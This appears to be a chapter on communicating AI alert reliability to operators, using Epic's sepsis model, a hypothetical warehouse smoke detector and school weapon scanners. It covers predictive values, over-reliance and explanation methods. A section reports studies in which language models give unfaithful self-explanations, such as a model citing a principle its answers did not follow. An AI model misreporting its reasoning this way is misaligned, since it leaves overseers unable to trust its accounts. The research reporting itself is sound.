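Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 7 per cent involved sepsis (main results in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and raised false alarms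 for 17 per cent of the other stays. The formula above gives a predictive value of 12 per cent, as the researchers found.

A patient's chance of sepsis was therefore 12 per cent with an alert and 5 per cent without one, compared with 7 per cent overall. A nurse who already had some reason to worry about a patient would have learned little from an alert or the lack of one.

Epic's documentation reported better performance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 that the Michigan researchers measured. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins,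 based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison, in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled results from more than 900,000 cases into an average AUC of 0.65, but sites varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

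These results are for the first version of Epic's model. The second version, released in 2022, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

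| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per 100 visits | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-positive rate and the highest AUC of the four hospitals, but a smaller share of its alerts were true because sepsis was much rarer there. Scores were also not comparable between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory, so a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn what the scores meant.

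The share of true alerts also depends on what counts as true. The table counts an alert as right if the patient developed sepsis at any time later in the visit. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately and required sepsis to begin within 12 hours, the share fell to between 3 and 5 per cent. A nurse deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list could use the first figure, but one deciding whether to stop other work immediately needs the second. A similar ambiguity arises in the warehouse, where exhaust from a lorry's engine is real smoke but not a fire. Any figure the supervisor receives should come with a note of what the provider counted as a true alert.

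Even the 2026 results may overstate the model's accuracy. Its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, though the researchers saw no rise in recorded cases after the model's introduction. They recommend that hospitals validate the model locally. Anuja Vaidya, a healthcare industry reporter, quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying the company gives customers the same advice. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

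A warehouse may go for years without a fire, so its own records will not show what share of fires the software catches. That figure has to come from the provider's tests, unless the employer releases artificial smoke under the cameras. False alerts are much easier to count. If the warehouse has had 300 alerts and none was for a real fire, the share of alerts that are real is probably below 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 false alerts in a row. A notice for the supervisor could combine both sources: "300 alerts in this building since January, none of them a fire. In the maker's tests, the software caught 95 of 100 fires." The employer should restart the count after any software update that changes which scenes trigger an alert.

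### What people do with the figures

An accurate figure is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands asked 24 people to tell friend from foe in a simulation, using an aid whose reliability varied. Half were told how reliable it was, and they adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than those who had to work out the aid's reliability for themselves. The group was small, but this is some of the best support for telling operators how reliable a system is.

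Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, found more mixed results. Seventy adults searched sonar images for mines, sometimes with an aid that drew a box around anything suspicious. The aid raised false alarms on 12 per cent of mine-free images at one setting and on 24 per cent at the other, where it missed fewer mines. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. These participants trusted the aid more but were not measurably better at finding mines. Their willingness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings, whereas the other participants reported mines more readily at the setting with more false alarms, although mines were no more common there.

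The experiment also shows how easily percentages can be misstated. According to the printed script, participants heard that the aid would give a false alarm on 24 per cent of "the trials". The figure actually applied only to trials without a mine, which were half of the total, so participants should have expected 12 false alarms in 100 trials, not 24. A count, such as "12 of the next 100 images", would have been harder to get wrong. In research on reasoning about medical tests, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solved problems like the one about the million clips more often when they received counts instead of percentages. For the supervisor, "1 in 100 alerts is real" is therefore better than "predictive value: 1 per cent", and much better than "false-positive rate: 1 per cent", which has the same number but measures something different.

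Confidence scores for single cases have had similarly limited effects. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with the help of a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its errors. The night supervisor has some, since she knows when the cleaners work. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), seeing a measure of an aid's confidence did not reliably change people's trust, though the study had about 40 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

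People can also come to trust an aid more without relying on it more. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), explaining the aid raised people's trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but they agreed with its recommendations about as often as before. The aid was right 87 per cent of the time, and people followed it in 71 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

People can also use alarm systems too little. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) notes that they do so in most studies, and that person and system together often do worse than the system alone. In the mine experiment, the aid was right on 83 per cent of trials. Participants were right on 81 or 82 per cent with it and 84 per cent in their second round without it, so the aid did not make them more accurate.

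### Alarms with more than one level

An alarm can also show how likely it is to be right. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarm displays", which show how probable a real event is instead of only switching on or off. People did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. The displays could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily demand more attention.

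The warehouse's provider could do this by adding a second, higher threshold. With only one threshold, alerts are right about 1 time in 106, and operators can't tell which are more likely to be real. Suppose 70 of the 95 detected fires and 500 of the 9,999 false alerts score above the higher threshold. Upper-level alerts would then be right about 1 time in 8, and lower-level alerts, with 25 fires among 9,524 alerts, about 1 time in 380. Under the costs assumed earlier, an upper-level alert justifies clearing the building, while a lower-level alert justifies only a look.

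Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report that earlier research found three-stage systems (no alert and two levels of alert) had benefits over ordinary alarms set to go off easily, because people responded differently to each level and got better at telling true alerts from false ones. They compared three-stage systems with four-stage systems, which give more detail but may lead people to lump stages together.

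People may stop responding to the lower level, which in this example contains a quarter of the detected fires. Calling the upper level "Likely smoke" would be misleading, because its alerts would be right only one time in eight, and most people would not call that likely. It would be more accurate to label the levels by what the supervisor should do, such as "Look now" and "Clear the building", and to explain the odds in training.

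### Whether a low figure makes people ignore alerts

An employer might reasonably worry that a supervisor who learns that 99 alerts in 100 are false will stop looking at them. Knocton and colleagues cite research in which people complied less with an aid when fewer of its alerts were true. Some people also act on about the same share of alerts as they expect to be true. A supervisor who opened the picture for 1 alert in 100, chosen at random, would see about one of the 95 detected fires.

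The evidence from driving is less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that drivers ignored warning sounds in an experiment with false alarms, whether the system was more or less reliable. It also cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different rates of false alarms. Evidently, other things besides the rate of false alarms also affect whether people respond.

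If the supervisor were not told the figure, she would still form an opinion, since she can see that most alerts are false. Her estimate may be too low. If 1 alert in 106 is real, there is a 39 per cent chance that her first hundred alerts will all be false, and she could reasonably conclude that the system is never right. Telling her that about 1 in 100 alerts is real would then raise her estimate and give her a reason to keep looking.

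In the mine experiment, people who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more. This offers only weak reassurance for the warehouse, because half the images contained mines and roughly four in five or more of the aid's boxes were correct. A figure of 1 in 100 could well have a different effect. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing whether operators do better with the predictive value than with error rates.

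Until somebody does, it is most sensible to give the count together with the action and the reason for it: "About 1 in 100 of these alerts is a real fire. Open the picture every time, because it takes ten seconds and a fire here spreads fast." At that rate, the supervisor would spend less than twenty minutes looking at pictures for each fire she found. If the true figure were 1 in 1,750 and every alert required a three-minute walk, she would walk for nearly 90 hours per fire, and she would soon stop, however the message was worded. The employer would then need to reduce the false alarms or pay somebody to check the alerts first.

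## Why the alert was raised

A predictive value describes a whole group of alerts. If 1 alert in 100 from the warehouse's software is real, the supervisor still has to work out whether tonight's is the one, and an explanation of that alert might help her. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 user studies on explanations. It notes that explanations can be pictures, words or numbers, and that most are still static, so the recipient cannot question them. The provider could choose among at least six forms of explanation for the alert from camera 14.

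| Form | What the supervisor might receive |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Ten seconds of video from the loading bay |
| Highlighted region | A still picture with a red patch over a grey plume |
| Ranked factors | "Grey colour +0.40, rising movement +0.30" |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier clips, each with a note of what staff found |
| What would have changed the result | "No alert if the plume had cleared within two seconds" |
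| Written reason | "A grey plume is rising beside the trailer, which suggests smoke." |

### The picture and the highlighted region

A video clip is the camera's recording, attached to the alert with no new computation. It is not strictly an explanation, because it does not show what in the picture produced the score, but an untrained person can probably do more with it than with any of the other forms. The supervisor knows what her loading bay normally looks like, and in the clip she may see a flame, or a cleaner pushing a machine. The main danger is that the software will select a misleading part of the recording. If it sends only the frame with the highest score, she sees the moment when the steam looked most like smoke and misses the seconds afterwards when it vanished.

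Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to highlight part of a picture. The image model turns the picture into a coarse grid of learned features, such as soft edges or grey textures. Grad-CAM calculates how much the smoke score would change if each feature were slightly stronger. It weights each feature by that amount, adds up the weighted features in each cell of the grid and colours the cells by their totals. *Multi-modal deep learning methods for classification of chest diseases* uses red for the areas of a chest scan that mattered most to the result and blue for those that mattered least.

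The supervisor can check whether the red patch is on something that could be smoke. If it covers a lamp or the time stamp in the corner, she has reason to doubt the alert. Models do make such mistakes. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes research on models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on position markers, annotations and image borders.

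A red patch on the plume is much less useful, because it shows the supervisor that the plume raised the score but not whether the plume is smoke or steam. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* reports the same difficulty with lung scans, where Grad-CAM maps highlighted the nodules but were too coarse to distinguish benign ones from malignant ones. A sharper map would not help the supervisor much, since it would only outline the plume more exactly.

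### Ranked factors

Other systems list the inputs that contributed most to a score. A nurse might see "heart rate, temperature, age" beside a sepsis alert. Many such lists use Shapley values, which divide the rise in the score among the inputs.

Let n be the number of factors, and let v(S) be the score when the model has only the factors in a set S. The contribution of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

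The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the rise in the score when factor i is added to the set. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over all the orders in which the factors could be added.

Suppose the warehouse's model used only two factors, grey colour and rising movement, and gave these scores:

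| Factors available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Grey colour only | 0.30 |
| Rising movement only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With two factors, each weight is one half. Colour adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.60 if it joins second, so its contribution is the average, 0.40. Movement adds 0.10 if first and 0.50 if second, so its contribution is 0.30. The two contributions add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

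The contributions always add up in this way, which can make the list look more complete than it is. The alert needed both colour and movement to reach the threshold of 0.55, but "+0.40, +0.30" does not show that. The supervisor can check that the plume is grey and rising, but steam with the same colour and movement would produce the same list.

The calculation also needs a score for a clip without colour, but no such clip exists. The software has to substitute a colour, perhaps the average of other clips, and a different choice would give different contributions. The number of combinations doubles with each extra factor and passes a million at 20 factors, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the contributions. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the original model's scores for slightly altered versions of the case. Both methods only approximate how the original model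 reached its result, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*.

### Past cases and changed cases

The software finds similar past cases by describing each clip as a list of numbers from inside the model and looking for the stored clips with the closest numbers. The supervisor can compare the pictures by eye. If all three show a floor-cleaning machine and look like tonight's clip, she has a fairly good reason to expect steam.

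However, the matches depend on the model's measure of similarity, and a model that confuses steam with smoke may rate clips of either as close matches. The matches also depend on which clips are in the archive. If it holds 500 clips of smoke and 20 of steam, most of the matches will probably show smoke, even if this loading bay has only ever produced steam.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a small change to the input that would have brought the score below the threshold. If the explanation is "No alert if the plume had cleared within two seconds", the supervisor can open the live picture and see whether the plume is still there. But a change that would have prevented the alert would not necessarily have made the building safe. For example, smoke that drifts behind a trailer after one second also stops counting towards an alert. Many other changes, such as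 a darker picture or a smaller plume, might also have prevented the alert, but the supervisor sees only the one the software chose.

People seem to like counterfactuals. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 non-experts. Counterfactual images did better than two kinds of highlighting on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These measures do not show whether people made better decisions.

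### A reason in words

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and generates text, can produce a reason for its answer in ordinary sentences. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that the model generates before its answer and uses to reach it from a justification that the model generates afterward.

A warehouse system could instead use a smoke detector to raise the alert and a separate language model to describe the picture. The language model would then have no information about what raised the detector's score. It might describe the loading bay accurately, but any reason it gave for the alert would be a guess.

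The supervisor can check the description against the clip to see whether there is a plume beside the trailer. She cannot check "which suggests smoke" in the same way, because that is the conclusion she is trying to test. When a fluent sentence combines the two, she may mistake the conclusion for part of the description.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which report what produced the output, from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. Recipients cannot easily tell which kind they have. In 86.7 per cent of evaluations in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing a heatmap. The paper cautions that experts' agreement with a heatmap does not prove that the heatmap reflects how the model reached its result.

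Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

One such test removes the evidence that an explanation cites. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked models to answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. They then edited the visual details cited in each explanation and asked again. Across 120 questions and several models, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and the evidence that affected the answers. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds that a model may properly keep its answer if the rest of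 the picture supports it, but its explanation should no longer cite the missing detail. In one example, the model kept its answer and its explanation still mentioned strings, which did not fit the edited picture.

The warehouse's provider could run this test itself by erasing the plume from a set of test clips and checking whether the written reasons still mention a plume.

Reasoning that comes before an answer is not necessarily more faithful than a justification that comes after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by removing objects from pictures. When removing an object greatly changed the probabilities of the answers, explanations given after the answer mentioned that object more consistently than reasoning given before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025)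 found that models designed to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

The best case for models' own explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict the model's answers to similar questions. If A is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and B the accuracy with it, they measure the gain as:

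gain = (B − A) / (1 − A)

If an observer predicts 70 per cent of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading ones from 2025, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is another reason to doubt explanations from a separate language model in the warehouse.

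However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one test, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so it cannot have based its first answer on that principle. The observers in this study were AI models and the cases were short written descriptions, so it is unclear whether a supervisor would learn as much from an explanation of a video alert.

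The smallest models gave highly misleading explanations most often, about 13 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for leading models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits to a text that were meant to change their own answers, and the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, so size seems to matter mainly among smaller models. This is relevant to a provider that runs a small model on a computer in the warehouse.

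Some researchers doubt that these tests measure faithfulness at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they assume a stable link between a model's reasoning and its output, but a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. Until a provider has tested the written reasons its product gives, it would be more honest to label them "automatic description of the picture" than "reason for the alert".

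### When the recommendation is wrong

An operator most needs an explanation when the system is wrong, because a good one might reveal the mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations do this. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 questions of the kind used in admission tests for US law schools. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the law-school questions. If the AI had been much more accurate than people, participants could have done well simply by copying it.

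About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others saw both plus an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument prepared by a person for the law-school questions. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted phrases were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score alone in any of the tasks.

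For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects that the averages didn't show. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. For example, a review might begin with praise and end with a complaint. If the AI highlighted the praise, a reader could easily stop there and miss the complaint.

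On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be sceptical. The researchers also showed participants evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less with the AI when it was uncertain, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

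The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help experts notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the causes of respiratory failure in real cases, using chest X-rays and other information about the patients. Each was assigned three cases with an ordinary AI model and three with a deliberately biased one, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

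Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | AI prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a small further loss to a gain of about 7 points. The heatmaps seem to have exposed the flaw, as their designers intended. But to benefit from them, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted bones were irrelevant to pneumonia, reject the prediction and then make the diagnosis unaided. Even a faithful explanation can therefore fail to help someone who does not see what it implies.

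Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Making it cheaper to check

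Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking much easier than doing the whole task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in five studies with 731 people in total, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured how often people accepted the wrong suggestions.

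The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no measurable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort the path saves, which is small in a maze that is already easy to solve but large when following a path is much quicker than searching for one.

The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more of them, about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents. Over-reliance therefore depends partly on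 effort and reward, which an employer can change.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a correct path proves that the exit is right, and anybody can see the error in a wrong one. If steam triggers the warehouse's alert, the red patch on the plume has no such visible error.

### Whether verification is what matters

Fok and Weld generalize from this difference, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They consider its faithfulness to the model's reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, if a supervisor checks a battery charger because of a made-up reason and finds it smouldering, that reason has helped her more than an accurate list of a thousand model weights would have.

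A review of 29 results from earlier experiments examined whether people and AI together had done better than either alone. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the combination did not do better. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, as in the maze task, and the combination did better every time. In the other three, the combination did better even though the explanation did not let people verify the answer, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

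Fok and Weld also give two reasons why explanations without verification often fail. An AI may be wrong for a credible reason, as when it mistakes a rising grey plume of steam for smoke. It may also be right for a bad reason, and if the red patch is on a lamp while thin smoke drifts past the racks, the supervisor may dismiss a true alert because the explanation looks absurd.

The pattern in the 29 results is striking, but the two researchers classified the explanations themselves, after the outcomes were known. They acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree, so they could have labelled an explanation verifiable because it worked. Their test is also demanding, because an explanation that made nurses more accurate would still fail it if the AI alone did better than the nurses it assisted.

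The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, in which ordinary people read radiology reports. On some tasks, both the AI and people working without it were wrong. When people saw explanations of the AI's wrong predictions on these tasks, their judgements shifted towards the right answer. The explanations apparently made them reconsider their own reasoning, not just check the AI's. Fok and Weld could reply that the explanations must have drawn attention to evidence that allowed partial verification, but if any explanation that helps counts as verification, no experiment could refute the claim.

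Other favourable results are weaker evidence. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with heatmaps. They saw the heatmaps on their second reading of the same scans, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Its participants could have improved by accepting advice more readily, which would make them less accurate when the advice was wrong.

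### Explanation styles for security analysts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, studied a task closer to the supervisor's. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security sorted simulated computer-security alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each handled 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation.

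| | Confidence only | Written reason | What would change the result | Confidence with optional reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals and the combined style led to significantly better decisions than confidence or written reasons alone, and the difference between those two was not significant. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them without question. An untrained night supervisor would probably be at least as likely to do this.

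The study tested each style on only 96 decisions. It had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any style was better than no explanation. The paper does not report how often the AI was right, or give separate results for when it was right and when it was wrong. This means the higher accuracy could come from people checking the AI better, or from people accepting its output more often if it was mostly right. The "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire score for trust, so a higher value shows that people trusted the system more, but not that their trust was better placed. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and describes the recommendations as preliminary.

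The results also fit Fok and Weld's claim fairly well. In one counterfactual, the system would have given the alert a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. An analyst can look up that address. The warehouse equivalent would be a statement like "A cleaning machine has been running under camera 14 since 02:05", which the supervisor can confirm by looking at the live picture or calling the cleaner.

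### What the supervisor can verify

The most useful evidence for a smoke alert is whatever helps the operator tell smoke from steam. A clip that continues for ten seconds after the alert may show the plume thinning out, and a second camera may show where it comes from. Checking either takes far less time than a three-minute walk. Although a visible flame confirms the alert, a fire may still be smouldering behind a trailer when the picture looks clear.

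Some alerts predict events that nobody can verify yet. A nurse cannot confirm that a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours. If the alert lists the readings that raised the score, she can check them, for example by measuring the temperature again in case someone entered it wrongly. This can reveal errors in the data, but it doesn't show whether the model's prediction is sound when the data are correct.

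Heatmaps and ranked factors are more useful to the provider than to operators, because the provider has time to compare hundreds of alerts. If heatmaps of false alerts from several warehouses keep highlighting the same type of lamp, the provider's engineers have found something to correct. Fok and Weld accept this use of explanations. The explanations must be faithful to how the system reached its result, because an engineer who follows a plausible but false reason will correct the wrong fault.

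## Where the system does not work

An explanation of one alert cannot show whether the software suits the building it monitors. The provider may have tested its smoke detector in bright, half-empty warehouses, while the supervisor works in a dim one with full racks. A system's operating conditions are the places, inputs and populations for which somebody has tested it. Outside those conditions, nobody can say with much confidence how often its alerts are right or how many fires it misses.

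### Limits an operator can act on

Microsoft's *Pattern 2D*, a guide for designers of AI products, recommends warning people about the specific conditions in which a system performs worse. Such a warning is actionable if it helps them correct the condition, supervise the system more closely or stop using it until conditions improve. "Performance may vary with lighting" is true of almost any camera system, so it gives the supervisor no reason to do anything differently. The warnings in this table are invented.

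| Kind of limit | Vague warning | Warning the operator can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Untested conditions | "Results may vary in poor light." | "Nobody has tested the software with the bay lights off. Leave them on, or walk through the bay every hour." |
| Blind spots | "Coverage may be incomplete." | "No camera can see behind parked trailers or into the battery room. Check both on your rounds." |
| Missing or stale data | "Alerts depend on the network." | "Camera 14 has sent no picture since 01:40. Watch the loading bay yourself until it is back." |
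| Groups with worse performance | "Accuracy may differ between patients." | "The alarm misses more falls among wheelchair users. Keep up their hourly checks even when it is silent." |
| Changes since testing | "We improve the product continually." | "We moved camera 3 on Tuesday and have not retested it. Include its aisle in your rounds until Friday's test." |

The provider could not write the right-hand column alone. It may know that its software works poorly in dim light, but only the logistics company knows that the night shift turns off half the lamps. The provider therefore has to state each limit precisely enough for the employer to work out which rooms, times and tasks it affects.

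When operators are warned that a system is less accurate for a group of people, they also need to know whether it misses more events or raises more false alarms. If a hospital's fall alarm misses more falls among wheelchair users, nurses should check on them more often, but extra checks would achieve little if the problem is false alarms. Nurses who are told only that the alarm is "less accurate" for these patients could dismiss alerts about the people it already serves worst.

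Such differences are hard to establish. Epic's first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, but this does not prove that it did worse for individual cancer patients, because those hospitals may have differed in other ways. A hospital would have to compare error rates between groups in its own records, where the numbers may be small. If an alarm misses 1 in 10 falls overall and 4 of 20 in one group, chance alone would produce at least that many misses in the group about 13 per cent of the time. The hospital might still tell its nurses about the gap, since an extra check takes little time, but it should say that the evidence is weak.

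### Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old student in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school used software from Omnilert that searches camera images for visible guns. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the system was active but did not detect the gun. Omnilert's vice president of marketing said there were cameras at the location, but that the gun did not appear in view of the cameras running gun detection.

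Staff could easily overlook that some cameras do not run detection, because cameras with and without it may look the same. A more accurate model or a lower threshold would not have helped, since the gun was not in any picture the software analysed. Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable detection on all eligible cameras "where feasible", which suggests that some cameras will remain without it.

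Wider coverage might have produced an alert without preventing the shooting. The student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, so even if the software had recognised the gun at once, people in the cafeteria would have had very little time to react.

A detector can also miss something directly in front of it. In Utica, New York, in 2022, a student carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv's entry scanners and, police say, later attacked a classmate with it. Undark reports that experts have particular doubts about how well AI systems identify knives and smaller weapons. A guard who knows this would not treat a silent scanner as proof that a bag is safe, especially if there were another reason for concern.

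Having people review the alerts does not close these gaps. ZeroEyes, which sells a system similar to Omnilert's, told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Staff there can reject a false alarm, but they see no live pictures in which to notice a gun that the software missed.

### What staff should know about coverage

School staff or a night supervisor can interpret silence only if they know:

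- which cameras or entrances run detection, marked on a plan of the building;
- what the software looks for, such as a gun in plain view but not a gun in a bag;
- the hours when it runs;
- how they will find out that part of it has stopped;
- what they should do in the places it does not cover.

A plan of the system's blind spots could help somebody prepare an attack, so a school has good reason not to publish it. The school should still share the plan with the people who supervise the corridors, because they may watch the cafeteria less carefully if they wrongly believe that the system covers it.

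Coverage also changes the meaning of a provider's test results. Let c be the share of fires that start in view of a working camera running detection, and s the sensitivity, here the share of those fires that the software catches. If the software misses every fire that starts out of view, then:

share of all fires caught = c × s

Suppose 70 per cent of the warehouse's fires would start in view of the cameras, and the software catches 95 per cent of those. It would catch 66.5 per cent of all fires and miss about one in three. A supervisor who read "caught 95 of 100 fires in tests" might expect it to miss only one in twenty. If the software caught 99 per cent of the fires in view, it would still catch only 69.3 per cent of all fires. Moving the cameras so that 90 per cent of fires started in view would raise the share caught to 85.5 per cent, even with the current software.

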